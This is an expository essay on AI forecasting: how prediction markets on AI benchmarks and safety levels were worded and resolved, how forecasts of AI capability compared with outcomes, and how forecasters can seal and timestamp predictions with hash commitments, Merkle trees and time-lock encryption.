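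Traders argued about this figure for months on a related market, Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* One compared OpenAI's test to a school exam with unlimited time and internet access, and thought companies' own scores were useless for comparing models. Another replied that a system is still a real AI system if it makes many attempts and compares its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Both points are reasonable because the two scores measure different things, as ARC Prize's two test setups do.

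The writer of the 30 percent market specified in advance that any credible report would count, including blog posts, so anyone who wanted to forecast Epoch's figure needed a different question.

A rule can also depend on information that the developer keeps private. Manifold's 2025 markets, like the one for Tier 4, excluded systems that cost more than human mathematicians. A trader asked how the resolver would treat the 25 percent score that OpenAI had reported for o3, since nobody outside the company knew the cost. The resolver estimated what the AI and people would cost at different scores and calculated that the costs were equal at 16 percent. He then reconsidered whether a social media post gave the cost per problem or in total, and got 24 percent. The two estimates fell in separate answer ranges, 10–20 and 20–30 percent, so his reading of the post could have decided which traders won.

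### Leaderboards that change

Chatbot Arena can adjust its rankings for the style of answers, such as length and formatting. Polymarket has run separate markets with this adjustment on and off. In December 2025, Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* specified the default setting and added that this meant "style control on". Without that addition, a change to the default could have changed the winner.

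The rules also changed between markets. Accrue's *Best AI model on April 17?* resolved to the model with the highest score. Accrue's *Best AI model on May 8?* resolved by rank and used the score only to break ties. The two methods will usually give the same winner, but a chart that joins April's prices to May's treats two different questions as one. In the May market, any model missing from the original list counted as "Other", so a trader who expected an unreleased model to win had to buy that option.

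Polymarket's rules for a missing leaderboard vary between markets. If the Arena disappears permanently, Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* requires another source. Its *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* resolves to No, even if AI progress continues. The second rule is easier to apply, but it makes traders bet partly on whether the website will survive.

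### Safety levels that the developer redefines

Anthropic's safety policy originally sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter precautions at each higher level. The Manifold market *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-4 or higher* covered announcements before the end of 2025. The policy quoted in the market described ASL-4 as "not yet defined", so traders had to guess both what the level would mean and whether a model would reach it. According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Anthropic later set capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning tests it had promised in 2023.

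Anthropic has since changed its tiers again. FutureSearch, a company that uses AI to make forecasts, now considers whether Anthropic will make an "ASL-4-equivalent" determination before 21 May 2027. To count, Anthropic must formally and publicly state that a model has crossed a next-tier threshold in chemistry and biology, cybersecurity or automated AI research, or that it has activated equivalent safeguards.

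On 10 November 2026 Anthropic said in a stock market filing that it had met its AI research threshold. FutureSearch decided that this didn't settle the question, because the statement was about the company as a whole, named no model, and relied on expected progress rather than the observed abilities of current models. It gave a 78 percent chance that something else would settle the question in time. FutureSearch's decision is a fair reading of the wording, but someone who wanted to know whether Anthropic thought AI research was speeding up to a dangerous degree would probably have taken the filing as a clear yes.

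Tying the question to one version of the policy avoids this problem by keeping the meaning constant. A Manifold market on ASL-3 used version 1.0 of Anthropic's standard and would become void if the company adopted a policy against disclosing the result. But a developer has little reason to keep judging new models by a policy it has replaced. A better question would describe the capability without relying on the policy's terms and name an outside judge to decide whether a later tier is equivalent. The author should also specify whether a statement about the whole company counts.

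### FrontierMath Tier 4, before and after

Before the revision, Epoch had estimated in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* that 5 to 10 percent of FrontierMath's problems had errors. A trader on Manifold's *Will an AI score over 80% on FrontierMath Benchmark in 2025* argued that 90 percent would be much harder to reach than 80, because about a tenth of the problems couldn't be answered correctly.

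On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI warned in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final figure was higher, at 42 percent, according to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which presents the version released on 12 June. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed seven, leaving 43.

The same model can get very different scores on the two versions. Suppose it can solve 28 of the 31 unchanged problems and ten of the 12 corrected ones, and that the errors had made all 19 faulty problems impossible to get right. It would score 56 percent on the original 50 problems and 88 percent on the revised 43. (Epoch's published scores leave out two public problems, which changes the figures slightly.)

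In May, traders on Manifold's Tier 4 market gave a 16 percent chance that the best score would reach at least 80 percent by the end of the year. Four days after the revision, traders on Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* put the chance at 98.9 percent. Much of the jump probably came from correcting the test, though better models may also have contributed.

Metaculus annulled the Tier 4 part of its question, probably because of the revision, and resolved the other three parts normally. This was fair to the forecasters but discarded their Tier 4 forecasts as evidence. Manifold's Tier 4 market allows the revised test to count, but Lifland has to judge whether its difficulty is "comparable", given that the mathematics is similar but the scores are much higher. For the 2025 FrontierMath markets, the resolver had instead promised that the original test would count.

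Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >80% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?* also accepts only the original benchmark, "even if new tiers or problems are added". That rule doesn't cover corrections, and Epoch AI corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, too many to count as a small repair. The original test had also changed over time. According to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the limit on the number of tokens models could use rose tenfold in November 2025, and two problems and the affected scores were corrected in January 2026.

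A question about such a test should therefore name the version and limit repairs, as Ann did when she allowed the maintainers of CodeTrial to withdraw up to ten faulty tasks. If a revision exceeds the limit, forecasts made before its announcement should still count for the original version, if someone publishes a score on it. The platform should open a separate question for the revised version and ask for new forecasts, since a forecast of 60 percent on the old test may have been low only because the forecaster expected errors in it. For Tier 4, this would have meant closing the original question on 11 May and opening a new one on 12 June. Epoch could also have published scores on the 31 problems common to both versions, so that readers could distinguish progress in the models from the effect of repairs to the test.

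## How forecasts of AI capabilities have turned out

Since 2021, the best AI models have usually scored higher on benchmarks than forecasters expected, sometimes by a wide margin. Forecasters overestimated some other things, such as how much AI would help novices in a laboratory. For most of the benchmark questions, they predicted the best score that any model would reach by a given date, so they could be right without knowing which company's next model would achieve it.

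### Competition mathematics

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. The forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. One benchmark was MATH, a set of contest problems from Steinhardt's research group. The best model at the time solved 6.9 percent of them. The forecasters expected 12.7 percent by June 2022 and just over 50 percent by June 2025. Steinhardt writes in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) that the second figure surprised him because most people would score below 50 percent. The best score on 30 June 2022 was 50.3 percent, about the level the forecasters had expected for June 2025.

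Google published that result on the day the question resolved. The previous record was about 7 percent, so if the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecast would have been six points too high instead of 38 points too low.

The forecasters also expected a score of 57.1 percent on the MMLU exam, and the result was about 68 percent. Both results were far in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. But they were slightly too optimistic about a fourth benchmark, which measured how well image recognition withstands deliberate attacks.

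Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a poor job. Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty they could express, which may have made some forecasts too narrow. But he had also commissioned a forecast from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, which used software without that limit. Samotsvety thought there was only about a one in four chance that the MATH record would pass 50.3 percent by 2026.

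In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for the following June, and they did much better. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. He judged in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) that Metaculus had done slightly better than he had, and that the Hypermind forecasters had again been far too low on MMLU. A Hypermind contestant commented on the post that he had skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score many months before the public did.

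### Experts and superforecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 people. Some were experts in subjects such as AI and biology, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, that had resolved by 2025. The two groups gave these probabilities to what actually happened on four AI questions:

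| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Better language models raised all four scores, so the four results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four independent ones. A single question would favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by between two and four to one, while four independent questions would favour them by about 65 to 1. Steinhardt suggests that the experts may also have had an advantage on MATH because they had heard about Google's result before submitting their first forecasts.

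The olympiad result also depended partly on luck. Models from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. If one of the five had been harder, the models might not have won gold that year.

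Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Members of both groups typically did no better than a rule that continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median didn't clearly beat that rule either.

The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as they actually did.

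### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the start of 2025, 421 people took a forecasting survey run by AI Digest, a publication that explains AI developments. Most found it through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
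|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name advancing technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

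The FrontierMath forecast was very close to the eventual result because two opposite errors cancelled out. OpenAI announced o3's score while the survey was open. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30 percent below the eventual result, and the median forecast made afterward was about 10 percent above it.

Developers reported high scores on Cybench, although some forecasters had thought they would be reluctant to because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny.

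Respondents could also give 80 percent intervals. Across the five benchmarks, 81 percent of the 684 valid intervals contained the result, very close to the 80 percent expected from well-calibrated forecasts. But hundreds of people were forecasting the same few results, so this is much weaker evidence of calibration than 684 separate questions would provide. For revenue, only 58 percent of the intervals contained the result.

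Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. The median forecast was a 60 percent chance of an increase in cybersecurity, 65 percent in model autonomy, and 30 percent in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for always forecasting 50 percent. A fourth question, about persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI removed the category from its framework.

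### Cotra's entry

Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the METR analysis of OpenAI's pretraining losses, finished third in the AI Digest survey. She registered her forecasts on 13 December 2024 and reviewed them a year later on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, where o3 raised the record about a week after she submitted her forecast. She also underestimated revenue, predicting about $17 billion when the actual figure was about $30.5 billion.

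Cotra first thought she had misread the revenue question as asking for total revenue for the year, which did come to about $17 billion. The question asked for annualised revenue, meaning December's revenue multiplied by 12. She then realised that she must have multiplied the survey's starting figure by her expected growth rate. If so, misreading the question would have made little difference, because the starting figure was already annualised.

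That starting figure was too low. The survey used an OpenAI revenue number from August 2024, and Epoch AI puts the three companies' total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Cotra's forecast implied growth by a factor of about 3.8, which would have given $24 billion from the $6.4 billion baseline, so the outdated number accounts for about half of her error. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was actually by a factor of about 4.8.

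Her revenue forecast was too low despite her high rank. The median forecast was even lower, at $16 billion, and a ranking can't reveal an error that nearly everyone shares. Her written explanation let others separate the bad baseline from the bad growth rate.

### A virology test and a laboratory trial

In another study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top general forecasters when AI would reach certain dangerous capabilities. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to troubleshoot laboratory procedures. Most participants expected this after 2030. The study reports that OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, months after the survey and before the study came out. In the test's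 original results, reported in *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, o3 scored 43.8 percent, while virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities.

This error matters more than a missed mathematics score because the experts also expected the capability to raise the risk of a deadly epidemic. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising fivefold to 1.5 percent if AI matched the top team. The experts thought that was at least five years away, so a government that scheduled its precautions by their forecast would have been years late.

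In a later study, forecasters made the opposite error and overestimated how well people would do with AI. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to learn laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models from mid-2025. Before the results were known, 77 forecasters predicted what share of each group would complete all three core tasks. As Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the median forecast for the group with AI was 27 percent, but only 5.2 percent of that group succeeded, compared with 6.6 percent of the group without it.

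If the groups were about the same size, those percentages represent four and five people. With so few successes, the trial can't rule out that AI helped a little. But if the forecast had been right, about 21 people in the AI group would have succeeded. Superforecasters came closest, with a median forecast of 16 percent, and virologists were furthest off, with 40 percent.

The two studies are compatible, because a model can answer written questions about a failed experiment better than a virologist even if a beginner using a model still can't do the experiment. People who think about biological risk had underestimated how well models would answer such questions and overestimated how much AI would help beginners do the experiments. After learning the result of the trial, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the annual risk of a large human-caused outbreak from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

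### Early checks on forecasts for 2026

AI Digest ran another survey for 2026, which nobody can fully score until the year ends. Cotra published her own forecasts in January, including five tasks she gave AI about an 80 percent chance of doing by the end of the year and five harder tasks she gave it about a 20 percent chance of doing. In August she checked all ten in a post for Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from the AI models Fable and Sol.

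AI had clearly completed two of the five easier tasks. It had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at the 2026 mathematical olympiad, where several systems got full marks. It could probably also create a simple visual novel game that people would buy. It seemed close to making a coherent four-minute video, and it was unclear whether it could organise a child's birthday party. It had arguably completed one of the five harder tasks, producing research good enough for a top mathematics journal. Cotra counted that task as done "in spirit", although her forecast had specified writing the paper and several people told her that AI still couldn't explain its results well enough.

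Cotra concluded that AI was reaching milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted, but her probabilities may not have been far off. They implied that AI would complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by 31 December, and by mid-August it had completed roughly three easier tasks and one harder one. Her forecast of a 24-hour time horizon was less accurate, and by early March she already thought it was clearly too low.

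Forecasters have sometimes overestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI automating its own research and reaching superintelligence within three years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two of the scenario's creators, found that measurable progress in 2025 had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this estimate to about 75 percent in July 2026. The scenario predicted that the best model would score 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5 percent. It slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue, predicting $18 billion when the actual figure was about $20 billion.

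Lifland and Kokotajlo got 65 percent by grouping the predictions by category before averaging. When they averaged all the predictions individually, they got 75 percent. The time horizon result also depends on which forecast is used, because the original graph contained an error. Progress was 66 percent as fast as in the published curve and 104 percent as fast as in a central trajectory from the model behind that curve.

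### Eighteen months of forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* explains that the eighth survey repeated a question from the first, so LEAP can now track how the groups' views change as well as whether they were right.

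The writer Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025. In October 2026 he compared its forecasts, and his own, with what had happened. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts' forecasts were closer but still too low.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
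|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% from Todd, who was more optimistic than most | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | 23% from Todd, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest task that AI completes 80% of the time, by METR's measure, end of 2026 | 3 hours from most forecasters, 6 from Todd | 3 hours by April 2026 |
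| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion from superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% from most forecasters | 5.7% |

The miss on FrontierMath is probably smaller than it looks. The panel made its forecasts before Epoch AI found errors in more than 40 percent of the problems, and the 94 percent score is almost certainly from the corrected test. If every error had made its problem unsolvable, the same model would have scored about 54 percent on the original. Todd's forecast would still have been too low, but by 22 points instead of 62.

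Different groups of forecasters can also make very different predictions about the same test. At the start of 2025, AI Digest's respondents predicted that the FrontierMath record would reach 40 percent within a year. Months later, most LEAP panellists expected less than 32 percent by the end of 2026. The AI Digest respondents were unusually confident of fast progress, and their prediction on this question was right.

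The largest error Todd describes was about mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

Forecasts of wider economic effects were more accurate. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. Todd predicted that the leading companies' revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026, which may have been too optimistic.

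Todd found that company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Things they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of public statements, also found that most predictions about 2025 were too optimistic. For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code by September of that year. The collection notes a selection effect, because people who make striking near-term predictions are more likely to expect a lot from AI. Forecasters' most quoted statements would therefore suggest that people overestimate AI, while the surveys suggest that people underestimate it.

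Some LEAP questions will be hard to resolve. In February 2026 the panel forecast when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a near tie. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, the company that represents many superforecasters, objects that the human forecasts in this comparison all date from 2024, while the AI models keep improving.

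### Why so many forecasts were too low

Part of the reason is that forecasters gave too little weight to the recent trend. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 Todd couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last. He often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued.

Todd also misjudged how scores grow. He now thinks that a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a benchmark is about as much progress as one from 10 to 20. If a score rises from 2 to 4 percent in a year, adding two points a year gives 10 percent three years later, while doubling every year gives 32 percent. Doubling must slow as the score approaches 100 percent, but new benchmarks usually start near the bottom, where assuming steady point gains causes the largest error.

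The choice of questions probably contributed as well. Researchers design benchmarks that current models fail, and developers then work to improve their scores. Questions about the best score by any model also count only the most successful attempt, so progress on them is likely to be faster than progress in AI generally. Cotra similarly noted that she had chosen her ten tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks also tend to be easier for AI. By contrast, forecasters overestimated the resistance of image recognition to attacks, the success of novices in a laboratory and public concern about technology.

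The starting score also affects how large the errors can be. Because records don't fall, a forecast of 12.7 percent made when the MATH record was 6.9 percent could be at most 5.8 points too high, but up to 87 points too low. This makes forecasts look too low on average even if forecasters are calibrated. It doesn't explain why results exceeded the median forecast so often, since a calibrated forecaster's median should be too low only about half the time.

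The choice of benchmarks can't explain the errors in the revenue forecasts either. Revenue depends on whether customers find the products useful, and nobody designed it as a test that AI would fail at first. AI Digest's forecasters still predicted far too little revenue for 2025, and LEAP's superforecasters predicted too little for 2026. An outdated baseline explains some of the first error, but nobody has shown that it explains any of the second.

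The misses also provide less evidence than their number suggests. Google's result on MATH surprised both Hypermind's forecasters and many in the 2022 tournament. Models that reason at length before answering, such as o3, later raised scores in mathematics, programming and virology at about the same time. Dozens of forecasts may therefore have failed because of two or three surprises, and the next surprise could be that progress is slower than forecast.

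A survey could test whether the forecasters or the questions are biased by drawing its benchmarks at random from all those published in the past few years, including ones that developers rarely mention. It could also include measures of real use and ask the same questions every year. If results were still above the median forecast much more than half the time over several years, the forecasters would be the source of the bias. Raising every forecast in the meantime would be risky. AI Digest's respondents raised their FrontierMath forecasts after o3 and overshot, and their SWE-bench Verified forecast was already seven points too high.

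## Sealing a prediction and proving its date

Most of the forecasters described so far published their predictions openly. A developer may not want to do that for its next model, because a predicted pretraining loss could show competitors how much computing power it plans to use. An evaluator might worry that a public forecast would influence the people running the test. Both can instead publish a sealed commitment, a short value that fixes the prediction while keeping it secret, and reveal the prediction once the result is known.

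A commitment has to be hiding, meaning that nobody can work out the prediction from the published value, and binding, meaning that the author can't later open it to show a different prediction. If Ann writes her forecast on a public noticeboard in permanent ink, it is binding, but everyone can read it. Keeping it in her desk drawer hides it but lets her swap the note.

### From a text to a hash

Ann can get both properties from a hash function, the formula that computes a file's hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 digits and letters. In an example from Peter Todd, who created the timestamping service OpenTimestamps, a file containing only "Hello World!" has a SHA-256 hash that begins with 03ba204e. Everyone who hashes that file gets the same value, but nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its hash or to find two files with the same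 hash.

The formula for Ann's commitment is

*C* = SHA-256(nonce, text)

where the nonce is a long random number that she uses only once. She proceeds as follows:

1. She writes the prediction in its final form, with her name and every field of the record.
2. Her computer generates a nonce of 128 random bits.
3. She puts the nonce and the text into one file and hashes it.
4. She publishes the hash, *C*, and keeps the file private.
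5. After the result is known, she publishes the nonce and the text.
6. Anyone can put the two together in the same way, hash them, and check that the result is *C*.

Without the nonce, the commitment wouldn't hide Ann's text. If the text were simply "yes", Ben could hash "yes" and "no" and see which one matched. A longer text doesn't help much if Ben knows its format. Suppose he knows everything in Ann's record except the two ends of her predicted range and the probability she gave it. The 1,001 possible scores from 0.0 to 100.0 make about 500,000 possible ranges. With 99 possible percentages for each, Ben has about 50 million texts to try, and an ordinary computer can hash them all within minutes. With the nonce, he also has to guess one of 3.4 × 10³⁸ random numbers. At a trillion guesses a second, trying them all would take about 10¹⁹ years.

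The nonce also needs a fixed length. Suppose Ann writes her text directly after the nonce, which ends in 7, and the text begins with "5.0 percent". She could later claim that the 7 was part of the text and that she had predicted 75.0 percent. The hash would still match because the file would be the same. She can't do this if everyone knows that the nonce has exactly 32 characters.

Ann has to keep the exact file, because an extra space would change the hash. If she loses the nonce, she can't open the commitment, and readers can't tell whether she lost it or decided not to reveal her prediction.

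### Proving the date

The hash shows what Ann wrote but not when she wrote it. She can prove the date by getting a signed timestamp from a timestamping authority, recording the hash in the Bitcoin blockchain, or posting it somewhere public.

*Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), known as RFC 3161, sets out the standard procedure for timestamp authorities. Ann sends the authority only her hash, so it never sees her prediction. The authority adds the time and a serial number, signs the result with a secret key that it uses only for timestamps, and sends it back. *Policy Requirements for Time-Stamping Authorities (TSAs)* (Pinkas, Pope and Ross, 2003) requires the time to be accurate to within one second.

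Readers have to trust the authority's clock, honesty and security. Anyone who stole the signing key could produce timestamps with false dates, so Adams and colleagues say that people can no longer trust any timestamp signed with that key. They suggest getting timestamps from two authorities. They also recommend renewing old timestamps, because every key has a limited life. Pinkas and colleagues warn that readers may be unable to verify a timestamp after the authority's certificate expires, which could matter for a forecast about 2035.

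OpenTimestamps avoids relying on a single authority. It uses Bitcoin, a digital currency whose transactions many independent computers record in a shared public chain of blocks. Each block's header contains the approximate time and a hash that depends on every transaction in the block. OpenTimestamps puts a value that depends on Ann's hash into a transaction. A different text would have produced a different header, so Ann's text must have existed before the block. To forge an old date, someone would have to rebuild that block and all later ones faster than the rest of the network adds new ones.

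According to Peter Todd, a Bitcoin block's time is very likely accurate to within two or three hours, even if a sizeable minority of the people creating blocks try to falsify it, and almost certainly accurate to within a day. OpenTimestamps' *A timestamping proof standard* offers free servers that require no registration. Ann's browser computes the hash, so the text never leaves her computer. She gets a provisional receipt in about a second and can download the full proof a few hours later. She needs the full proof because the provisional receipt is useless if the servers shut down. The servers can't fake a date, since readers check the full proof against the Bitcoin chain.

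The simplest method is to post the hash on a social network or forum. Readers have to trust the site's operator, who could change the date, and Ann could delete the post. Copies on independent archives reduce both risks. A newspaper advertisement is harder to alter because thousands of people have copies, but it dates the hash only to the day. Mailing yourself a sealed letter is much weaker evidence, because you can mail an open envelope and fill it later.

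| Method | Whom readers have to trust | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp authority | The authority, including its clock and the security of its key | One second or better |
| OpenTimestamps | The Bitcoin network as a whole | Two or three hours, almost certainly within a day |
| Public post | The site's operator, or archives that copied the post | Usually a minute |
| Newspaper | The people who keep copies | One day |

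Any of these methods is precise enough for a forecast sealed months before a model's release. Their difference in precision matters when a forecast and a result come out close together. If someone had sealed a forecast of Google's 2022 MATH score on the morning the score came out, a Bitcoin timestamp might not have shown which came first. Ann can also combine methods at almost no cost. Parrinello's *YouSaidThat* describes a tool that gets both a Bitcoin timestamp and one from an authority, so a reader who distrusts one can check the other.

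A timestamp proves only that a text existed by a certain date. It doesn't prove who wrote it, and RFC 3161 forbids authorities from including the requester's identity in the timestamp. Ben could therefore post Ann's hash as his own, wait for her to reveal the text, and claim to have written it. Ann can prevent this by including her name in the text before she hashes it. A timestamp also doesn't show whether the author had inside information.

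### Hundreds of predictions under one hash

A developer might make hundreds of forecasts about one model and want to open them at different times. It could reveal its benchmark forecasts at release, for example, but keep its forecast of the pretraining loss sealed for another year. If it hashed all the forecasts together in one file, it would have to reveal the whole file to open any of them.

A Merkle tree solves this problem. Suppose Ann has four predictions, and has made commitments *C*₁ to *C*₄, each with its own nonce. She hashes *C*₁ and *C*₂ together to get *A*, and *C*₃ and *C*₄ together to get *B*. Then she hashes *A* and *B* together to get the root, which is the only value she has to publish and timestamp.

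To open the third prediction, Ann reveals its text and nonce, along with *C*₄ and *A*. A reader computes *C*₃ from the text and nonce, hashes it with *C*₄ to get *B*, hashes *A* with *B*, and compares the result with the root. The other three texts stay hidden. But the reader now has *C*₄, so he could try to guess the fourth prediction if it had no nonce of its own.

Doubling the number of predictions adds only one hash to each proof. With 512 predictions, Ann has to reveal nine hashes, or 288 bytes, along with the text and nonce. Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive* reports that Peter Todd used the same method to timestamp 750 million files. A single tree of that size would need about 30 hashes per file.

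For a few hundred predictions, Ann could also publish a plain list of commitments. The list would be several pages long, but it would show how many predictions she had made. A root hides that number, making it easier for her to seal contradictory predictions and open only the ones that came true.

### Opening without the author's consent

With a hash, Ann decides whether to reveal her prediction. She can give up that choice by using time-lock encryption, which keeps the text unreadable until a set date and then lets anyone read it.

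One early approach was to encrypt the text so that decrypting it required years of computation. How long that will take is hard to predict, because computers and methods improve. *tlock*, by Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler, mentions a puzzle that the cryptographer Ron Rivest released in 1999 and expected to last 35 years. Two independent efforts solved it in 2019, fifteen years early. One took three and a half years on an ordinary processor, and the other took two months on specialised hardware.

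Gailly and colleagues use a network called drand instead. The League of Entropy, a group that includes companies, universities and foundations, runs the network, which publishes a digital signature at regular intervals. The current version, launched in August 2023, publishes one every three seconds (drand, 2023). Each signature belongs to a numbered round, so Ann can calculate which round will fall at noon on 1 July 2027. She encrypts her prediction using that round's number and the network's public key, and publishes the encrypted text. The network needs no information about her text. Once it publishes that round's signature, anyone can use the signature to decrypt the prediction, and Ann can't stop them. Each round has only one valid signature, so the encrypted text can't decrypt to two different predictions.

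Each member holds a share of a secret key, and in October 2023 at least 12 of the 22 members had to combine their shares to produce a signature. If 12 members colluded, they could compute all future signatures and open everything early. At least 12 members also have to keep the network running for the text to open on time. Gailly and colleagues warn that a quantum computer could break the encryption completely.

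The network also has to last until the opening date. An earlier version, fastnet, started in March 2023, but drand's developers soon found that its signatures didn't comply with a technical standard. Romailler (2023), in *fastnet is being sunset, long live quicknet*, announced that fastnet would shut down that December. The members would delete their shares of the key, so nobody could ever decrypt a text locked to a later date. The developers couldn't warn everyone affected because they didn't know who was using the network. drand later postponed the shutdown to early 2024, which gave people more time to lock their texts again on the new network.

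The replacement seems reliable so far. League of Entropy's *DRAND network status* shows the main network running without interruption over a 90-day period. However, drand's *fastnet sunsetting dates are set* reports that Protocol Labs, which had looked after drand for four years, spun off the team into a separate company. Karma's *Q1 Resharing ceremony and maintenance* lists funded maintenance work only through the last quarter of 2026. It is therefore reasonable to lock a forecast for six months but risky to lock one until 2032. Ann can also publish an ordinary hash commitment to the same text, which she can open herself if the network fails.

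Another drawback is that drand opens a text on a fixed date, so if Northfield delays its model, Ann's forecast may open before the test and influence it. Gailly and colleagues describe an extension in which a network publishes a signature once some other condition is met, but if the condition were a model's release, the network's members would have to decide whether the model had come out. A time lock also can't be undone, so a developer that had locked a forecast about a biological weapons test couldn't keep it closed if it later realised that the details were dangerous.

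### Writing the prediction afterwards

In *Herding Hash Functions and the Nostradamus Attack*, Kelsey and Kohno (2006) showed how a cheat could publish a hash before an event and write a matching prediction afterwards. The Cryptopals programming exercise *Kelsey and Kohno's Nostradamus Attack* gives the example of someone who claims to have predicted the scores of all 2,430 games in a baseball season.

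The attack uses the way that many hash functions, including SHA-256, process a text. They read it in blocks, and after each block they hold an internal value that depends on everything read so far. If two different beginnings lead to the same internal value, adding the same ending to both gives the same hash. The cheat takes advantage of this in four steps:

1. Before the season, he starts with a huge number of internal values and searches for pairs of blocks that bring two of them to the same value. He repeats this with the results until all the paths lead to one final hash, like a funnel.
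2. He publishes that hash as his sealed prediction.
3. After the season, he writes down the real scores and tries one extra block after another until the internal value matches one of those at the top of the funnel.
4. He adds the blocks that lead from there to the bottom. The finished text contains the correct scores and has the hash that he published months earlier.

Some versions take less computation. If the cheat knows all the possible outcomes in advance, he can build the funnel from them and skip the search in the third step. A forecast of a single benchmark score, for example, has only 1,001 possible outcomes if scores are given to one decimal place. With a list of yes-or-no questions, for each question he can find a "yes" sentence and a "no" sentence that lead to the same internal value, and later use whichever turns out to be right.

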